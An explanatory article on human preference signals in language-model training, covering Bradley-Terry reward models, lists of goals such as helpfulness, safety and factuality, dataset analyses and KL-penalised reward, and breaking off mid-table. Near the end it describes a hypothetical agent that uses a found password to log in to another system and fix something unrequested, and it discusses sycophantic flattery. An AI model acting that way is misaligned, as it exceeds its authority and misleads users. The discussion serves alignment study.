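# Human preference signals in language model training, classified by goal: helpfulness, safety, factuality and style

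## Preference signals and the two meanings of "objective"

Developers train language models partly on preference signals, which are judgements that one of a model's answers is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad. These judgements can come from a person, a second model or a program. The best-known use of preference signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring model to the judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers used this kind of training for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

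Developers want the judgements to serve four goals. An answer should do what the user needs done (helpfulness), it should not cause or enable harm (safety), its claims should be true (factuality), and its length, format and tone should suit the occasion (style). These goals often favour the same answer, but when they conflict, it matters a great deal which one the judge had in mind. Whether anyone can sort preference signals by goal, and whether the goal then determines how to train a model, depends on what the signals contain.

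### From predicting text to judging answers

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers feed it a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the tokens before it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

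$$\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is a text and $x_i$ its $i$-th token. The result is a model that continues text plausibly. Nothing in the formula favours answering a question over, say, following it with five more questions, and whatever is false or abusive in the training text counts as much as the rest.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains on them. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later went into ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means a probability distribution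 $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The same prompt can therefore produce two different answers, which judges can compare.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), learning from demonstrations only works where people can produce good ones, it struggles to exceed the demonstrator's skill, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a core reason preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Comparisons are also quick to collect. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

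Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets. Answer A is long, warm and wrong, B is short, curt and right, C is a refusal, and D is right but buried in caveats. Few people could write the ideal reply, which takes a pharmacist's knowledge and some tact, but almost anyone could rank these four. The ranking may be bad, though, because a judge who does not know the pharmacology cannot see directly that A is wrong. Lambert also notes a separate problem, which is that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and sometimes all of them are incorrect.

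### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a pile of comparisons does not supply one. The standard bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The derivation is short, and Lambert sets it out in full. Suppose that every answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

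$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network produces positive and negative numbers alike, so it is convenient to write $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability thus depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

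The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of a next token. Call that number $r_\theta(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. Developers choose $\theta$ to make the choices that judges actually made as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ this amounts to minimising

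$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

the Bradley-Terry loss. Say a labeller preferred A to B. If the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss on that pair is 0.31, and if it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 1$, which comes to −0.27 in the case where model and labeller agree and −0.73 where they disagree. So the pairs that the model gets wrong change its scores the most.

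The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and a score of zero has no natural meaning. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. A high score therefore predicts that judges would pick an answer over lower-scoring answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't establish that the answer is good.

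The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement between judges as random scatter around one underlying score. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of these labellers' choices, and the models predicted the choices of those labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the other labellers with 69.6%. People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns chatbots that remember details about their users, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it is probably well short of 100%. Some of this disagreement will be carelessness and some may come from judges applying different standards, but the loss does not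 distinguish between the two.

### Forms and sources of a signal

Comparisons dominate, but a judge can express a preference in other ways. The table applies four common forms to the painkiller question.

| Form | An example | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison or ranking | "B is better than A" | Easier to give than a rating, and steadier | Little information per label, and no reason |
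| Rating | "A: 4 out of 5" | Works on a single answer | Judges use the scale differently |
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down for C | Users can give it with one click | One bit, with no alternative to measure against |
| Written critique | "D is right, but the answer comes in the last line" | Contains the reason | More work to collect, and harder to turn into a score |

The main argument for comparisons over ratings is that they are more consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons are less biased and subjective because the judge has an explicit baseline, but warn that each label carries so little information that a reward model can mistake an accidental feature for the cause of the preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also describes preferences as varying less between annotators than ratings do, but still calls preference data highly subjective. In *Bridging the Gap*,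 a survey of feedback for text generation, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) add that asking a person for a single score can be ill-defined, and that scores may not distinguish answers of similar quality.

Developers often collect more detail than they use. Anthropic's early labellers marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss to train the reward model. Other projects ask for separate marks on qualities such as fluency and relevance, so the data record which quality each mark is about. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the list of feedback types to demonstrations, corrections of an answer and general descriptions of what is desirable.

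Paid labellers are the classic source of preference signals, but they are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at around $500,000. Users supply signals when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick one of two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Another language model can do the labelling, typically under written instructions, and Jiang and colleagues say this is appealing because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Rules can also generate preferences without a judge. For example, a correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and a short program can check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, if the prompt asked for that. Some rules are cruder, such as one dataset's assumption that larger models write better answers than smaller ones.

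Researchers disagree about which of these still count as *human* preference signals. Jiang and colleagues treat labels from models and from rules of thumb as simulated human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about what the system should do. Their criterion is useful if it is applied to who sets the standard of judgement rather than who does the labelling. When a model ranks the painkiller answers by principles that people wrote, people decided what "better" means and the model applied it (perhaps badly), so the signal is indirectly human. When a program checks a sum, somebody chose the test, but whether the sum is right doesn't depend on anyone's approval. That signal is not a human preference, although developers can use it at the same point in training. Most real signals fall between these cases. For example,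 a labeller who looks up the drug combination before choosing B is reporting partly a preference and partly a fact.

### Goal and training loss

Research papers use the word "objective" for both what a signal is for and what a training procedure computes. Ouyang and colleagues use both meanings in one sentence, contrasting the language modelling objective, predicting the next token on a web page, with "the objective 'follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely'". The first is a formula that a computer can evaluate, while the second describes behaviour, and somebody has to judge whether an answer fits it.

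The surveys also use "objective" in these two senses. Fernandes and colleagues use "feedback objective" for the behaviour that the feedback should bring about, such as keeping all the core information in a summary, even if that makes it longer, or staying polite and harmless in dialogue. They sort the work they review mainly into helpfulness and harmlessness, and leave out honesty because, they say, none of the work addresses it directly. Jiang and colleagues also sort methods by objective, but they mean the quantity that training maximises, such as the expected reward of the model's answers or the probability of the answers that people preferred. This gives them four families of methods. The two classifications are compatible, because a method has a place in both.

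From here on, "goal" means the property of answers that a signal should improve, and "training loss" means the formula that a training procedure minimises. (Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so Jiang's families count as families of training losses.) The goal and the training loss can vary independently. A developer can fit one reward model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of safety with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so only the data differ. A developer who wants safer answers can fine-tune on safe answers alone or train a reward model on comparisons. These two methods use different losses for the same goal.

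The question that judges answer therefore determines which goal their preferences reflect. The InstructGPT project changed this question between training and evaluation. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first where the criteria conflicted. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what the researchers really cared about. The same pair of answers could thus earn opposite labels at the two stages, even if every labeller followed the instructions.

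### What "A preferred to B" leaves out

Suppose the training data for the painkiller question contains one line: A preferred to B. The labeller may have liked A's warmth, which is a judgement of style, or found A more useful because it covered more ground, which is a judgement of helpfulness. The labeller may also have mistakenly believed that A was true and B false, which is a judgement of factuality, or thought that B was too curt for a medical matter and A was safer to tell a patient, which is a judgement of safety. The recorded line would be the same in all four cases. These reasons would lead to quite different preferences on the next question, but the line doesn't indicate which of them a reward model should generalise from.

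*Tracing How Annotators Think* includes a case in which an annotator judged which of two answers was more helpful to someone looking for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The preferred answer said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that "it's used as a weapon", and the annotator's estimated gaze concentrated on that phrase. Amusement is one possible explanation, but the label marks the answer only as the more helpful of the two.

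Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgement but never reaches the reward model. Their examples include the goal behind a comparison. They let the value of an answer depend on both the answer $a$ and a hidden variable $z$, so the observed chance of $a$ beating $b$ is an average over $z$. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

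In a hypothetical case, 60% of judges go by manner and rank the painkiller answers A, D, C, B, while the other 40% go by accuracy and clarity and rank them B, D, C, A. On average, D wins 67% of its comparisons with the other three answers, A wins 60%, B wins 40% and C wins 33%. The reward model therefore gives its highest score to D, the answer buried in caveats, even though no judge ranked it first and most judges prefer A to it. The percentages also don't reflect how strong the preferences are. They would be the same if the judges who care about manner had only a mild preference and the others thought that A could put someone in hospital. A method that averaged the judges' actual valuations would account for this difference.

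Researchers can try to recover the missing reasons afterwards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) infers written principles that could explain a set of labels. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups responses by topic, measures which features the labels reward or penalise within each group, and keeps only the effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. Either method can reveal, for example, that a dataset favours long answers, and the *Anatomy* method can help show whether it does so only where length makes sense. But these findings are hypotheses about tendencies across many labels. They can't establish why a labeller chose a particular label, which is known only if whoever collected the data asked about one goal at a time or recorded the reason.

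## Sorting feedback by goal

A developer needs a list of goals before asking labellers about one goal at a time, and research groups have drawn up different lists. Nearly all include helpfulness and safety under some name. The groups disagree about whether truth is a separate goal or part of helpfulness, and few include style.

### The main lists

The best-known list of goals comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021), which calls an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, answers concisely and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous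 acts, and takes care when giving sensitive advice. The list includes style only as part of these goals, with conciseness under helpfulness and politeness under harmlessness.

In an appendix, Askell and colleagues point out that their three goals overlap. Helpfulness and harmlessness become the same goal if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to benefit someone always counts as harm. Honesty also reduces to the other two if people value it, because an assistant that serves their interests will then be honest. They keep the three goals separate because it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit than to weigh both on one scale, and because honesty is important enough to deserve separate attention. On this view, a list of goals reflects a choice about what to watch for, and two developers could reasonably choose differently.

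Google made it differently for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, measure quality, safety and groundedness. Quality is the average of three judgements by crowdworkers, on whether a response is sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone would be a poor measure, since a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. Groundedness is a ratio:

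$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{responses whose claims about the world have support in authoritative sources}}{\text{responses that make claims about the world}}.$$

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that a grounded response can still be false, because its source can be wrong. They assess helpfulness, which is not one of their three general measures, only when the model plays a set role, such as teaching. They count a response as helpful only if the user finds it both correct and useful.

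DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent that looks up information, had goals closer to Anthropic's. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wanted it to be helpful, correct and harmless. They replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. The change makes sense, because a labeller with a search engine can check whether a statement is true but not whether the model is misreporting what it "knows". They then split the goals into 23 rules, and some of the borders between goals look arbitrary. Claiming to have a physical body counts against correctness, while claiming to have feelings counts as harm. The rule against offering financial advice belongs to correctness, although a likely reason for it is that bad advice costs people money.

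Honesty has generally received little attention. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, includes it in the definition of an aligned assistant, but its authors believed that they were "just scratching the surface" of the problem. *Bridging the Gap*, the survey by Fernandes and colleagues that sets honesty aside, still covers plenty of feedback about accuracy but classes it under helpfulness, for instance when labellers judge whether a summary is accurate. When LaMDA is given a set role, a response must be true to count as helpful, whereas the survey treats truth as one part of helpfulness. A label of "accurate" could therefore count towards factuality or helpfulness, depending on which classification a developer follows.

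At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided helpfulness into separate attributes. For their dataset, *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators rated some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four attributes: correctness (all pertinent facts, without errors), coherence (consistency and clarity), complexity (intellectual depth) and verbosity (amount of detail). Safety is not among the attributes. UltraFeedback, another 2023 dataset, also has ratings for separate aspects, including truthfulness and instruction following, but GPT-4 supplied them. Wang and colleagues find such ratings hard to trust unless people check them afterwards.

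Recent surveys have mostly stopped sorting by goal. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, gives helpfulness, safety and task-specific correctness as examples of properties that a reward can reflect, but classifies methods by the source of the reward, the design of the reward model, the stage at which developers use it and the learning strategy. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, classifies feedback by its form.

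The table shows where each list puts the four goals.

| List | Helpfulness | Safety | Factuality | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Inside the other goals |
| LaMDA | Sensible and specific; "helpful" only in set roles | Safety | Groundedness | Interestingness, and consistency with a role |
| Sparrow | Helpful | Harmless | Correct | No separate goal |
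| Fernandes and colleagues' survey | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Inside helpfulness | No separate goal |
| HelpSteer | Overall helpfulness | Not rated | Correctness | Coherence and verbosity, arguably complexity |
| Wu's examples | Helpfulness | Safety | Task-specific correctness | Not mentioned |

### Instructions, labels and effects

Even with an agreed list of goals, a developer who calls a dataset "safety data" could mean that labellers were told to judge safety, that safer answers won more often, whatever the instructions were, or that training on the data makes a model safer.

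These three grounds can put the same judgements under different goals. Suppose a developer shows labellers the painkiller answers and asks which is the most accurate. The instruction makes this factuality data. But the labellers don't know the pharmacology, so they choose A, the long, warm and wrong answer, because it sounds thorough and assured. Over thousands of questions like this, their labels track length and confidence, which are matters of style. A model trained on the labels then writes longer and more confident medical answers, some of which tell people that a dangerous combination is fine, which affects safety.

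If a signal's goal is the property it is *meant* to improve, the instructions given to raters should determine that goal, and the labels and effects show whether the signal achieved it. Sparrow is easy to classify this way because Glaese and colleagues showed a participant a single rule, asked them to get the model to break it, and then asked whether it had. Anthropic's early interface is harder to classify because Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the most helpful and honest response, so one choice covered two goals. Some signals come with no instructions. A Reddit user who upvotes a comment isn't labelling training data and has no reason to think about which goal the vote will serve.

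A signal's effect on the trained model matters most to users, but it is a poor basis for classification because it also depends on the starting model, the training loss and the developer's other training data. The same dataset could make one model safer and leave another unchanged. Labels can at least be examined before training. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a short account of work on six datasets, starts from the observation that developers design datasets around goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but that it is unclear which attributes end up in the data.

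### What the labels track in seven datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to close the gap. Its method finds properties that distinguish the answers in a dataset, without using a predefined list, and then measures which of them predict the preferred answer.

It starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 of them here) that represents a text, such that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues subtract one embedding from the other:

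$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}.$$

The result contains information about how the answers differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses each difference into a few active features and then reconstructs it from them. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the property, and a negative value means that B does.

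A feature at this point is still only a number. To name it, the researchers give a language model five pairs on which the feature has a large value and ask what distinguishes the answers. They check the resulting description on 300 other pairs, where a second language model marks which answer fits it better. If these marks don't correlate significantly with the feature, they drop it. Only then do the human choices come in, through a logistic regression for each remaining feature $j$:

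$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of the feature, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how the feature relates to preference after controlling for length. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate to make it easier to interpret. They note that these are correlations, though a reward model can learn from a correlation just as well as from a cause.

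The first steps are informative even though they use no labels. If both answers in every pair are polite, labellers can't express a preference for politeness, whatever their instructions. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The Community Alignment answers came from one model instructed to show diverse values, and they differ mainly in subject matter, such as whether they mention social justice. The same instruction therefore produced data about different things, which seriously limits classification by instruction alone.

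The other five datasets are LMArena (votes by visitors to a website that shows answers from two anonymous models), HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons), Reddit comments with their votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the data mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. To see how much of the signal the features capture, the researchers compared their predictions with those of an ordinary reward model, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features average 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. When the improvement over guessing is compared within each dataset and the results are averaged, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement.

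The share varies widely around that average: it is 93% for LMArena but 30% for HH-RLHF. The readable features therefore do worst on a dataset that Anthropic collected explicitly for two of the goals, helpfulness and safety. This may be because the method uses only the answers, while the right reply to a harmful request depends on the request. Adding information about how prompt and answer interact raised the AUC of a related predictor on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, still well below the reward model's 0.789.

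Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, and these explanations can be used to test whether the features reflect people's real reasons. In 5,000 such cases, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is decent evidence that the method picks up things people notice, although about two in five explanations matched no active feature.

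The table lists some of the features and the goal each one seems to relate to. The goals in the last column are an interpretation, not taken from the research.

| Property of an answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 | Safety |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 | Safety |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 | Factuality or helpfulness |
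| Gives a definite answer without qualification | Reddit | +8 | Factuality or style |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 | Style |
| Uses slang or informal language | Reddit | +7 | Style |
| Stresses sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 | Probably helpfulness |
| Withholds an opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 | Unclear |

The sustainability result shows why a tracked property still needs interpretation. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the rejected answers brought up the environment where nobody had asked about it, for example in response to a request for an outfit for a formal event. A political preference is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn that sustainability is bad and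 apply this to a question about recycling.

The LMArena and HH-RLHF datasets contradict each other on safety. The strongest preference in the LMArena votes is against refusals. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs with the largest values, correct refusals of toxic requests lost to answers that supplied the toxic content. HH-RLHF annotators, however, tended to prefer refusals of unethical requests. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a mixture of these two would contain opposite preferences about refusals. But LMArena visitors were not instructed to judge safety. They vote for the answer that pleases them, and a refusal denies explicit content to someone who asked for it.

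The researchers then took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a small reward model (3 billion parameters) on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects such as maths did not change significantly. The paper's abstract reports this as a 37% safety gain, meaning 37 percentage points. Random choice would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the model favour unsafe answers quite systematically. Even after the change, it got more than half of the questions wrong. A chatbot trained against this reward model might improve by more or less.

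The researchers swapped the labels because the votes conflicted with a standard that the developer of a public chatbot would presumably apply. This overruled the voters rather than revealing what they really wanted. The labels for those pairs now reflect somebody else's judgement of safety instead of the asker's judgement of helpfulness.

None of this tests factuality much. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The HelpSteer ratings are more useful evidence about truth and helpfulness.

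### Do helpfulness and correctness come apart?

If annotators can tell the goals apart, their ratings of different attributes should sometimes differ. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with stronger models, about 1,000 annotators and at least three ratings for each answer. The table gives each attribute's correlation with overall helpfulness in both datasets, where 1 means the two ratings always rise and fall together.

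| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness are almost a single rating. In HelpSteer2, correctness explains 89% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation). In the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues report that all four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points.

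Wang and colleagues suggest that the two ratings are so close in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the answers from the newer models were coherent, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between good answers and bad ones. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. The definition of correctness requires *all* pertinent facts, so an answer that is true but incomplete scores lower on correctness, and completeness is a large part of being helpful. There may also be a halo effect, in which an annotator who likes an answer rates it higher on everything. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

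The HelpSteer2 annotators had no expertise in programming, so the researchers removed prompts that contained code. They also discarded about half of the annotations during quality control, and finally dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. A careful non-specialist can judge the answers that remain, but not the answers to the painkiller question, where the two ratings would differ if the annotators knew the truth. A high correlation in HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence that truth and helpfulness coincide in general.

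Verbosity, by contrast, has a near-zero correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, which suggests that annotators can rate an answer's length separately from its value. Length may still matter, because answers that are too short and answers that are too long can both lose marks and cancel out in a linear correlation. Unlike the other attributes, verbosity and complexity have no good end of the scale. An annotator who gives a 4 for verbosity reports that the answer is long, but not whether the length is good, so whoever uses the ratings later has to decide what level to aim for. When Wang and colleagues used the ratings to steer a model, they requested a 4 by default on all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity.

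### Lectures, hedges and flattery

Some answers are hard to sort because they involve several goals at once. It helps to classify the difference between two answers instead of the answers themselves.

The same refusal can provide a signal about safety, style or helpfulness, depending on the request and the answer it is compared with. For example, a model might respond to a request for bomb-building instructions by declining in three paragraphs about the value of human life. If labellers compare this with an answer that gives the instructions, the comparison concerns safety. If they compare it with a polite one-sentence refusal, both answers are equally safe and only the style differs. On the painkiller question, there is no dangerous information to withhold, so C fails at helpfulness whether it lectures or not. Where refusals lose votes, as on LMArena, voters could in principle be reacting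 to the lecturing. Movva and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the full explanation. After they removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, voters still disfavoured answers that avoided sexual content, to the same degree as before.

Hedging is harder to classify. Askell and colleagues place it under both honesty, as calibrated confidence, and harmlessness, as modesty in consequential advice. One test is whether the hedge varies with the model's chance of being wrong. If "this may raise your blood pressure" appears only when the model is unsure, the hedge contains information and belongs to factuality. The same warning above every medical answer contains none, and reflects either the developer's safety policy or a verbal habit. D, which buries its answer in caveats, looks like a verbal habit.

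The HH-RLHF result about uncertainty is difficult to interpret because the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. The 14-point penalty could be for honest doubt, evasiveness or both. The annotators may well have wanted a real answer where one was possible. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, and they cite earlier work that found training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

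Flattery is usually a matter of tone, but it can also make a reply false or incomplete. When two replies list the same faults in a short story and only one opens with a kind word, the comparison is purely about style. A reply that calls a bad story brilliant makes a false claim. A reply that praises the two good sentences and leaves out the rest falls between these cases. Users may well rate it as helpful, and a model that learns to give such replies at the expense of users' interests is sycophantic. In Community Alignment, an optimistic framing that omits criticism raises the win rate by 12 points, whereas Reddit voters favour a critical stance.

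The selective reply also shows how factuality differs from honesty. Every sentence in it is true, so it passes a factuality test. Askell and colleagues note in their appendix that honesty can mean stating only true claims or not causing false beliefs, and that these can conflict. The reply is honest only in the first sense. Replacing "honest" with "factual" as the criterion gives labellers something they can check, but they can then no longer object to this reply on grounds of truth.

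### What the four goals miss

Correct code is a fairly easy test of whether the list of four goals is complete. A function that passes its tests does what the user needs, so it counts as helpful. It isn't factual in any ordinary sense, because code makes few claims, though the model may add some, such as that the function handles empty input. The answer to a sum is a claim, so it falls under factuality, even though a program can check it in much the same way as the function. Wu's "task-specific correctness" covers both. It would be a reasonable fifth goal for a developer who mostly trains on checkable tasks, but everything it covers already falls under one of the four.

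Political neutrality is harder to classify by goal. PRISM annotators disliked answers that asserted definite opinions, and disliked answers that withheld any opinion on a controversial topic even more. Whether a model takes a side on abortion changes the content of the answer, so it isn't just style. Labellers can't check whether most such opinions are true or false, and it is debatable whether stating one causes harm. Sparrow's rules classify any claim to have opinions as a harm. Another developer could treat it as a matter of tone, and no fact about the answers would show that either classification was wrong.

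Some properties can only be judged across many answers. A model that claims 80% confidence is calibrated if it is right in about 80 of 100 such cases, so one correct answer can't show whether it is calibrated. Bias can also appear only across a set of answers, since each answer might break no rule while the whole set favours one group over another. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow better at following its rules but could also amplify unfairness across groups, which they call a distributional harm. Calibration fits under factuality and bias under safety, but the usual comparison of two answers to one prompt can't supply a signal for either.

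The clearest gap appears with agents, which are models that use tools to act as well as write answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair one file, and the agent also finds a password, logs in to another system and fixes a related fault there. The user has what they needed, the agent's report is truthful and pleasantly short, and nothing has broken. The second repair was wrong only because nobody authorised it, and a judge who reads only the final report won't find that problem. Feedback would have to cover the whole sequence of actions. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes this kind of feedback as increasingly relevant for agents.

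Askell and colleagues came close to covering this in 2021, when they considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. They thought that failures to do what was asked might deserve special attention. They present handleability as a property that can't be reduced to helpfulness or harmlessness, although an assistant without it is less helpful and more harmful. A developer can make it part of safety by adding "do not exceed your authority" to the safety policy. But labellers would then have to reward an agent for staying within its authority even when going further would have helped and done no visible damage, and labellers who look for harm in an answer have no reason to do so unless the policy tells them to.

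## Three uses of a preference signal: reward, selection and filtering

A developer can use a preference signal in three ways, whatever its goal. Reward-based fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers that score higher. Ranking-based selection samples several answers from the model and keeps the highest-ranked. Data filtering uses the signal to choose which existing text the model trains on. The same reward model can serve all three uses, but its mistakes have different consequences in each.

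The painkiller question illustrates all of them. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 to the refusal (C), 0.9 to the short, correct answer (B), 1.4 to the correct answer buried in caveats (D) and 2.0 to the long, warm and wrong answer (A). The methods use only these scores, so the calculations would be the same if A were correct.

### Reward with a penalty for drift

The simplest plan would be to maximise the expected score. However, the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that can write anything may find text that scores well for accidental reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, write the problem as

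$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

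To estimate the divergence, a developer samples answers from the new policy, divides each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept its earlier capabilities.

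The problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model could write only the four painkiller answers, each with a probability of 25%, the solution would look like this:

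| Answer | Score | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 8% | 2% | about 0% |
| B | 0.9 | 16% | 8% | about 0% |
| D | 1.4 | 27% | 21% | 0.2% |
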